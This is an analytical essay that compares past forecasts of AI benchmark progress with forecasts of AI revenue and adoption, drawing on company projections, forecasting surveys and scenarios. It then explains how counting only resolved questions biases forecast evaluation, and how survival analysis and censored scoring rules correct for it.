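All five forecasts were too low. OpenAI made the first within weeks of releasing ChatGPT, before it could know how many people would pay, and the result was almost four times as high. OpenAI's forecast for 2025 was much closer. Anthropic's result for 2025 was roughly double its base case, and it then passed the top of its range for 2026 about eight months early. Outside forecasts for 2025 were also too low.

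AI companies raising billions of dollars had at least as much reason to promise too much as carmakers did, yet these projections were too low. This may be because investors check a projection within a year or two, unlike a promise made on stage, so a company that wants to raise money again benefits from choosing a number it can beat. The two companies are also the most successful of their kind, and a start-up that fell short of its projections and closed would not be in the table.

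The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several of its monthly revenue targets that year, partly because it was losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic. Customers who switch between the two companies are still using AI, so the companies' combined revenue is a better guide to whether people expected deployment too soon than either company's revenue alone. OpenAI could have missed its targets even if AI sales as a whole grew faster than forecast.

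### A billion users

OpenAI's best-known user target was too optimistic. In late 2024, when ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, the company aimed to reach a billion within the following year. It announced 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million at the end of February 2026. It therefore missed the target by at least two months, though by the end of February it had added about 600 million of the 700 million users it needed.

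Few products have ever grown this fast, but the company had expected even faster growth, so the miss supports the premise that AI deployment comes later than forecast. Tripling in about fifteen months instead of more than tripling in thirteen is a mild miss compared with the robotaxi forecasts, some of which were wrong by a factor of several hundred. The company's figure was also a target rather than a forecast.

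### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep their jobs for a while because they would still have to specify what the software should do. These are deployment forecasts because they concern the share of work AI does. The 90 percent forecast had a final deadline of 10 September 2025.

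He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code that programmers everywhere produce, which is the plainest reading, he was clearly wrong. A month after he spoke, Microsoft's chief executive estimated that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. At Google, AI wrote around half of new code that autumn. Both companies were early adopters with their own AI tools.

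On the narrowest reading, the prediction covers only Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true there and at some companies Anthropic worked with. But in January 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 70% to 90% for the company as a whole and about 90% for Claude Code, its programming tool. The prediction was therefore at best only just right, even at the company with perhaps the most favourable conditions anywhere.

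Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of its new code, with engineers approving it, up from half the previous autumn. That was still short of 90%, seven months after Amodei's later deadline for that figure and a month after the date by which he thought AI might write nearly all code. Nobody measures AI's share of all the code in the world, so we can't say exactly how late his forecast will be for code overall.

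AI can also write a high share of a team's code without reducing how much the programmers write themselves. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines by hand every month, then starts using AI to generate another 90,000 lines of tests, prototypes and scripts that it would not otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers still write as much by hand as before. Estimates of the share vary because one company may count every generated line and another only the lines that pass review and enter the product.

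Around the time of this prediction, Anthropic's base case for its 2025 revenue was less than half of what it earned. Amodei thus overestimated how much of the world's code AI would write, even though his company underestimated how much customers would pay. Both errors are possible at once because a fairly small number of heavy users can produce a great deal of revenue while most other programmers work much as before.

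### How deeply people use AI

The Census rate and companies' user counts don't distinguish firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI from firms that occasionally use it to draft an email. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's more detailed questions from last winter, 57% of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer functions, and only 2% of firms said they had cut jobs because of it. LendingTree found in the same data that 85% of businesses using generative AI used it to write emails and other documents, and 13% used it to write or fix code.

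Individual use is often light too. According to Allen's figures, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but fewer than a third of those users had used it every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half of use a week. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found little change in the average number of AI technologies per business between September 2023 and June 2026.

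Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI but not how much they benefit, which could be far more than they spend or close to nothing. Some firms pay for subscriptions that few employees use, while hundreds of millions of people use free chatbots and add no subscription revenue. Researchers have tried to measure the benefit directly in trials of programmer productivity, with mixed results. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

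Few people wrote down in advance what effects they expected, so this part of the second premise is hard to test. Highfill and Samuels came closest to a test by comparing the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in each industry's output. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had wanted to widen their range of products. TechInformed reported that the economists found no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth where firms had wanted to automate work. The data cover whole industries, in which most firms did not use AI, so the study could easily have missed a real effect among the adopters.

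The executives gave a three-year forecast that can be checked later. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and to cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

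## Forecasters who predicted capability and real-world use together

Most of the robotaxi promises came from executives, while many of the capability forecasts that AI beat came from tournament participants and academics. The third premise is that the difference between capability and deployment forecasts remains when the forecasters and questions are comparable. The best test is to have the same people forecast both at about the same time, under the same scoring rules. A forecaster's general boldness or caution tends to affect both sets of forecasts, so a gap between their errors is more likely to come from the events themselves. The 2022 tournament came close to such a test, but the technologies that lagged there were hydrogen and carbon capture rather than AI.

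### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which opened in December 2024, asked 421 people to forecast AI benchmarks, risks, revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, respondents came mainly through the organisers' newsletter and X posts. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish about AI progress.

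The pace multipliers below are calculated from the other columns.

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
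| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The results for this group don't fit the asymmetry claim, which would require multipliers above 1 for the benchmarks and below 1 for revenue. Four of the five benchmarks finished above the median forecast, two of them only just. But revenue beat its forecast by more than any benchmark did.

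Cybench was the one large miss among the benchmarks. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents were too optimistic, and it isn't obvious why. Probably only 5% to 10% of the test's problems are faulty, and the models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a score close to the forecast looks achievable.

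The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

The RE-Bench and OSWorld results need similar care. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better, but nobody tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores are not quite from the same test.

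Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, roughly in line with the stated 80%. For revenue, only 58% did, so respondents' revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

The survey's forecasts for OpenAI's risk ratings tended to be too low, as they were for the benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and the 30% already mentioned for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These probabilities imply between one and two increases on average, and all three ratings rose.

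Public concern about AI is the only subject on which the outcome fell far short of the forecasts. Concern doesn't measure deployment, since people can use AI every day and still name inflation as the country's biggest problem. But the shortfall does suggest that people who work on AI overestimate how much attention everyone else will pay to it.

### The dispute over the starting revenue

The revenue result is the strongest evidence here against the second premise, but part of it comes from a mistake in the survey. The $4.7 billion figure shown to respondents used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by December OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. A respondent who applied a sensible growth rate to the outdated figure would have forecast too low a number.

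The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the corrected base gives:

$6.4 billion × 3.4 = $21.8 billion

That is still well below $30.4 billion. The shortfall drops from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion, so the old base accounts for about 40% of the original gap. Measured in doublings, the pace multiplier falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from what respondents wrote. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

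This correction favors the forecasters because it assumes that they all reached their forecasts by multiplying the base figure. Anyone who chose $16 billion for other reasons would have given the same answer from a higher base, so the correction should not reduce their error.

Respondents may also have misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole of 2025 instead of annualised revenue. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure, two clearly used the full year and 22 didn't make clear which they used. Misreading probably made little difference, because the starting figure was annualised and anyone who multiplied it would still have got an annualised forecast.

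Cotra finished third in the survey, although her errors for 2025 ran opposite to the asymmetry claim. She was too optimistic about benchmarks and not optimistic enough about real-world use, a record she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" in Planned Obsolescence. FrontierMath was the exception among the benchmarks, because o3 brought a jump in scores a week after she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024.

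She thought her revenue forecast of about $17 billion would have been only somewhat too low if she had used the correct base. Applying her growth rate to a base of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which supports this. She felt that in earlier years she had made the conventional mistake of underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness, but she hadn't written down clear predictions, so nobody can check. Her 2025 scores can't establish a general rule, but they show that a careful forecaster can make the opposite mistake, and that her memory of her earlier errors was a poor guide to her next ones.

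### *AI 2027* against events

The *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, covers capability, money and productivity together. The AI Futures Project reported in February 2026 that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the pace varies a good deal between individual predictions.

| Line | Prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
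| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the expected path | Rapid growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | About four months late |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | A higher level by the end of 2025 | Roughly the level once assumed for the start of the scenario | Well behind |

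The SWE-bench multiplier follows from three numbers. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, the prediction was 85%, and the best actual score by the middle of the year was 74.5%:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

The score rose at about a fifth of the expected pace. Over such a short period, a small difference in the score changes this ratio a lot, and a model scoring three points higher would have more than doubled it. But the forecast was clearly too high, because the best score at the end of December was 80.9%, still below the level predicted for midsummer.

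The time-horizon line has two multipliers because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the underlying model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph. The 0.66 figure is a fairer grade for the forecast readers saw in April 2025, but the 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

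Revenue was therefore the only one of the five lines clearly ahead of the scenario, which again contradicts the second premise. The valuation was late, but it reflects what investors expect the company to earn and is a poor measure of present use. The speed-up of AI research received a poor grade mainly because of the revised baseline described earlier.

The scenario also predicted that agents which operate a computer for their user would "struggle to get widespread usage" in mid-2025, and that they would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. The AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly right. People who expected very fast technical progress had therefore already allowed for the gap between a demonstration and a dependable product.

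In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concluded that AI agents had improved at coding over the previous three to five months faster than its staff had expected. The agents had also spread quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise comes from leaving out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removes the 0.19 for SWE-bench. The largest remaining error was the prediction that public concern about AI would grow. It had not risen at all on the chosen survey measure. The AI Futures Project suspects the measure more than the prediction, because AI seems much more prominent to its staff than it did a year earlier. The prediction that China's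 leadership would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 also appears to have been wrong.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The evidence most favourable to the asymmetry claim comes from an earlier period. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) tested the forecasts on those questions for bias.

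The forecast for each question was a probability distribution over possible values. Prieto calculated what percentage of that probability fell below the true value. If forecasters put 90% of their probability below the score that AI reached, they had expected too low a score. If forecasts were unbiased, these percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. The 69 questions together showed no evidence of bias, but the results differed by category.

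| Category | Example | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too low |
| Computing power | Calculations per dollar from the best chip | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of particular technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, although this result was less secure for the economic indicators. Prieto observed that one would expect this gap if AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its real-world effects lag behind.

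He also doubted that interpretation, with good reason. One computing question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The economic questions are more relevant, but technology shares fell sharply in 2022 as interest rates rose, which had little to do with how many people were using AI. None of the four categories measures use directly. The tournament is decent evidence for the first premise, at least for benchmarks before ChatGPT, but it provides very little evidence about the second.

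Its forecasts scored well below the site's average for questions of this kind, although about 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely. When forecasters expected too much, they usually missed by a wide margin, with the true value falling below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasts in an earlier Metaculus series on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction across the 34 questions that had resolved.

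### Sixty-nine predictions from the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. The report sorts them by topic, but its "industry" category mixes predictions about the use of AI products with those about start-up funding and company deals.

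The next table sorts the same predictions by what had to happen for each to come true. The wording and grades come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). "Capability" covers technical and research results, including three about the size of a model or its training data. "Deployment" covers predictions that needed customers, audiences, developers or organisations to use AI, or something made with it. "Other" covers investment, regulation, chips and corporate deals. The sorting is informal, and a few predictions could reasonably go in another category.

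| Type | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 69% |
| Deployment | 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 59% |
| Other | 40 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 51% |

Deployment predictions did slightly worse, as the asymmetry claim implies, but the gap of ten percentage points is barely more than one prediction out of eleven. The order reverses under the original topics, where the State of AI Report's own analysis of its reports up to 2024 gave it 75% on industry and 63% on research.

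All five deployment predictions made before 2024 were hits, though one said that self-driving would stay mostly at the research stage. Of the six made in 2024 and 2025, one was a hit, one was a partial hit and four were misses. Among capability predictions from the same two years, three were hits and one was a partial hit. These later results fit the claim quite well, but the deployment targets were ambitious. One required a major retailer to make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and another required a game generated in real time by AI to become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. A forecaster can miss targets like these without misjudging how fast ordinary use will grow.

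Some of the grades are lenient. The State of AI Report counted as correct the prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It cited "Heart on My Sleeve" and a song that reached number 27 in Germany, but the first apparently AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100 did so in 2026. Counting this prediction as wrong would cut the deployment score to 50%. The report also counted as correct the prediction that a small image model would match the record with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though the model it credited had about a fifth as many and scored slightly lower.

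This record is also limited because nearly all its predictions say that something will happen within a year. A miss shows that the forecaster expected it too soon, but a hit doesn't show whether it came sooner than the forecaster expected. The record can therefore show that forecasters were too optimistic about capability or deployment, but it can hardly ever show that they weren't optimistic enough.

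### Provisional results for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, with the AI Futures Project. The survey covers benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI tools and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The correct answers depend on values at the end of December, so every result so far is provisional.

Manifold, a prediction market, copied some of the survey's questions, so its traders' odds provide a comparable group forecast. *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covers FrontierMath's hardest problems. In February, its odds implied a median score of about 64% and a 13% chance of a score of at least 80%. By June, traders in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of a score of at least 80% at almost 99%. In March, the odds in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied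 a median of just under four months, close to the roughly 3.6 months reported in November.

Cotra's January forecasts are the best joint set for 2026 because one person published medians for both capability and revenue on the same day. The table gives the three most useful here, all from Planned Obsolescence.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | January value | Cotra's median | Latest sign | Provisional verdict |
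|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | About a working week | Too low |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 154 | 169 | 161 in August | About right or slightly too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $55 billion in April for the first two | Probably too low |

The index figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which took 161 as the current level in August. By then the index had risen by seven of the fifteen points Cotra expected, with about 60% of the year gone, and stronger models have come out since. Whether she underestimated capability in 2026 therefore depends on which of her two capability forecasts one checks, though she made them together and both concern the same AI systems.

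The revenue sign combines Anthropic's figure of over $30 billion in April with the roughly $25 billion that *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports for OpenAI that spring. Measured in doublings, nearly half of the year's expected growth happened within four months. Cotra gave an 80% chance that December's figure would be above $60 billion. She described her median of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

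A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reached a similar sum by extending the companies' growth in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, to $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of the year. The commenter contrasted this result with "common sense" and had no confident forecast.

Other forecasters expected too much revenue. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. The two-year scorecard found revenue well behind that sketch in the spring of 2026, with even the most generous estimate at around $60 billion. It left the capability prediction open because the 2027 deadline had not passed. If AI reaches that standard on time, his essay will be a clear example of the asymmetry claim.

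*AI 2027*'s valuation forecast for this year could also turn out too high. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Less bullish forecasters seem to have underestimated benchmark scores by more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested these forecasts were much too low.

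### How few independent tests there are

The three sets of forecasts for 2025 overlap too much to count as separate confirmations that revenue beat expectations. Cotra and several of the AI Futures Project's staff were among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, decided how the survey's questions resolved. All three sets cover SWE-bench Verified and AI company revenue. Their combined evidence is one revenue surprise, which came mostly from two companies in a single year, and results on a few benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together.

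The other two sets add more years, but the Metaculus tournament has no direct measures of use, and the State of AI Report has only eleven deployment predictions over seven years. No set has a long series in which the same people forecast both a capability and its use.

This evidence doesn't support the third premise. Benchmark forecasts were too low in the Metaculus tournament, mostly close in the AI Digest survey, and too high in *AI 2027* and in Cotra's forecasts for 2025. Revenue, the most direct measure of use in any of these sets, grew faster than nearly all of these forecasters expected, and the companies' own projections were also too low. In January 2025, changing every deployment forecast to a later date would have made the revenue forecasts less accurate.

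But nearly all of the deployment evidence here covers periods of about a year and concerns software that people can start using the day they subscribe. None of these sets of joint forecasts yet includes a scored forecast that, like the robotaxi promises, covered several years and depended on fleets of vehicles.

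## How counting only resolved forecasts makes events look early

When someone checks forecasts that look many years ahead, some of the events have happened and the rest have no date yet, which statisticians call censoring. If the checker scores only the events that have happened, most will seem to have come early, because the late ones are still missing. One-year forecasts mostly avoid this problem.

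### A forecaster with no bias

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 date questions about AI capabilities and gives each a median of ten years. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Arrival times follow an exponential distribution, so an event that hasn't happened yet always has the same chance, about 6.7%, of happening within the next year. The chance that an event happens within t years is:

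1 − 2^(−t/10)

After four years this comes to 0.24, so about 24 questions have resolved. All 24 events came before their ten-year median because only four years have passed. They took 1.9 years on average, which gives an average timing error of −8.1 years. Anyone who sees only these 24 will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimates AI.

| Years since the forecast | Resolved | Before the median | After the median | Share early |
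|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 30 | 88 | 50 | 38 | 57% |
| 40 | 94 | 50 | 44 | 53% |

The early events still outnumber the late ones after forty years, though by then the gap is small.

Now the same forecaster answers 100 questions about whether various AI deployments will happen within ten years. Arrival times follow the same distribution, so the forecaster gives each a 50% chance. Ten years later, 50 have happened and 50 haven't, exactly as forecast. But someone listing missed deadlines records only the 50 that haven't happened. Every deployment on that list is late, and half of them will take at least another ten years.

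The two records contain 24 capabilities, all early, and 50 deployments, all late. The forecasts were unbiased and both kinds of event arrived at the same rate, so the whole difference comes from how people counted. Waiting would gradually correct the capability record, but the deployment record would stay one-sided because it includes only missed forecasts.

Deadline questions can also make events look early, because a question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. If someone had checked the deployment questions after four years, 24 would have resolved, all "yes", and deployment would have looked early as well.

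### The surprisingly-early bias

Lehmann named this problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (December 2025). Unscheduled events, such as earthquakes or technical breakthroughs, can happen at any time, unlike elections or the release of quarterly growth figures.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and its own randomly chosen deadline. An imaginary forecaster knew every distribution exactly and gave the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then scored the resolved forecasts at ten evenly spaced moments. At the first nine, the events had happened more often than forecast, so the probabilities looked too low even though they were correct. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

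To measure this effect, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus in August 2024. Just 35 had a scheduled resolution date after that month. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. With those 35 questions included, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often at any given forecast probability than without them. The distortion is small, but it came from only 1.7% of the questions. In a collection of long-range AI forecasts, most of the questions might have dates still to come.

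The remedy is to count a forecast only once its scheduled resolution date has passed, even if the question resolved earlier. Metaculus already does this for its public track record. Tests of AI systems as forecasters need the same rule. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare the problem to a visitor from 2035 who already knows the answer and asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because nobody could know it was "no" until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way.

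The filter makes long-range forecasts hard to evaluate. After four years, it would leave none of the 100 date questions above to score. In a mixed collection, it leaves mainly short-range questions, which provide little evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. The filter also requires date questions to have an end point. On Metaculus, they have a range of dates and can resolve as later than its upper limit, as happened when a SpaceX booster had not flown by 29 March 2022. The filter keeps such a question only once that limit has passed.

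Lehmann prefers to solve this by collecting a probability for each period instead of a single probability for the whole span. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the following thirty years. The Survey gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. Nobody can fairly score the full set of thirty-year probabilities before 2038. If the Survey had given a separate probability for each year, people could already check the forecasts for the years that have passed.

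### A bias that filtering can reveal

Removing the early arrivals can reveal the opposite error, in which forecasters expect events too soon. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, kept only Metaculus questions whose outcome was bound to be known by August 2024, then compared 775 scheduled events with 798 unscheduled ones that could happen early. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, compared with only 17.1% of the unscheduled ones. Forecasters expected too many unscheduled events to happen by their deadlines.

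The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by the same person and balanced the two groups by topic. They attribute it to impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so a forecaster who gives an event a high probability may be rewarded early, while one who doubts it must wait until the deadline. Expecting too much change could produce the same numbers, but the timing of rewards more easily explains why forecasts were too low in a small group of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen.

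Only 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events concerned AI, and half of all the forecasts had horizons of less than four months, so the result may not carry over to AI forecasts made years in advance. If it does, it is evidence against the premise that forecasts place capability milestones too late. Technical milestones are unscheduled events, like product launches, so the same incentive would make forecasters expect both too soon.

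Hoga and Lehmann warn that grouping events by how long they took, to see whether the error grows with the wait, brings the selection problem back. Events that took under a year are mostly ones that came sooner than expected, even if every forecast was perfect. Grouping events by how much time the question allowed avoids this, because everyone knew that length in advance.

### What an early set of AI questions showed

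Metaculus's early questions about AI included 41 date questions, of which seven had resolved when the set was reviewed. Six of the seven events happened before their median forecast date, and five of those happened before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening. Without the 34 unresolved questions, these results look like strong support for the idea that AI arrives early.

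Including the other 34 questions changes the result. The table groups all 41 by the probability forecasters gave that the event would happen by the time of the review. Each forecast is the community's prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

| Forecast chance of having happened by the review | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
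| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts for the last three rows implied nearly six events even at the bottom of each range, but only four happened. The first row is hard to judge because some of its thirty events may have had a 1% chance and others a 24% chance. Across all rows, the forecasts implied between 6 and 16 events, and seven happened. That is compatible with accurate forecasts, but it is also weak evidence that AI arrived later than expected. The evidence is weak because one event in the last row had arguably happened, although Metaculus had not yet resolved the question.

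Results on deadline questions also suggest that developments came later than forecast. Forecasters expected about 17.5 of 41 developments to happen on time, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%. The true chance was higher, because one slow year for AI research could affect many of the questions. Censoring can't explain the shortfall, because leaving out open questions would have raised the share of "yes" answers. But most of these questions lasted less than three months, and some resolved "no" for mundane reasons. In one case, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody submitted the result to a journal as the question required.

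Of sixteen level questions, eight had results on the side of faster or less safe progress and eight on the side of slower or safer progress. Only two of the sixteen results fell within the forecasters' middle 50% range, where about eight should have been. The forecasters were far too confident on these questions, but they had no consistent bias about the speed of AI.

### Counting the questions that are still open

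The simplest protection is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers and to report on every one. Open questions then become evidence. In the calibrated example, 76 events have each gone four years without happening, which is 304 years of waiting in total. The 24 that happened add about 46 years. If the chance of an event stays constant over time, its yearly rate is the number of events divided by the total waiting time:

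24 / (304 + 46) = 0.069 per year

Dividing 0.693 by this rate gives a median arrival time of about ten years, as the forecaster predicted. The average for the resolved questions alone was 1.9 years.

Real events rarely happen at a constant rate, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate doesn't assume that they do. It is the best-known tool of survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis et al., 2021) explains how it works. Each time an event happens, the analyst calculates the share of cases still under observation that got through without one, and multiplies it by the shares from earlier events. A case that leaves the study counts up to the day it leaves.

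In a made-up example, ten questions about when different events will happen opened at different times, each with a median forecast of ten years. Four of the events have happened, after 2, 5, 8 and 12 years. The other six questions are still open after 4, 6, 9, 11, 13 and 15 years.

| Year of event | Questions under observation | Share that got through | Estimated chance of no event so far |
|---|---|---|---|
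| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 12 | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |

Three of the four resolved events came earlier than forecast, and the four took 6.75 years on average, so the forecasts look too late if only resolved questions are counted. When the open questions are included, the estimated chance of an event within ten years is 34%, compared with the forecast 50%, and the estimated median is twelve years. The forecasts then look slightly too early, although ten questions are far too few to establish either conclusion.

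The method relies on assumptions that AI forecasts may not meet. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that cases that drop out must have the same prospects as those that remain, and that people who join a study late must have the same chances as those who joined early. If AI progress is speeding up, questions that opened in 2024 will resolve faster than similar questions from 2016, and a single curve will not describe either group accurately. A question can also stay open only because nobody has got around to resolving it. The person who wrote many of the early Metaculus AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened.

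The same principle applies to scoring rival forecasters. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, cut off each forecast at the point where the data stop, and then score what remains. With a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the rule is:

- if the event happened at time t, the score is −ln f(t)
- if it had not happened by the cut-off c, the score is −ln(1 − F(c))

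Here f(t) is the forecaster's probability density for the event happening at time t, and F(c) is the forecaster's probability that it happens by time c.

Scoring only resolved questions rewards whoever names the earliest dates. Suppose a bolder forecaster had given all 100 questions in the calibrated example a median of two years. After four years, the bolder forecaster scores better on the 24 resolved questions, averaging 1.72 against 2.80 for the calibrated one (lower is better). Over all 100 questions, the calibrated forecaster scores better, averaging 0.88 against 1.47.

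This correction doesn't work for some forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) proves that when the data stop at a fixed time, a sound score exists for forecasts of a median date but not of an average date. An average depends on how late the last events will be, which isn't in the data yet. Even with medians, after four years of data, forecasts of ten years and twenty years get the same score because both count only as "later than four years".

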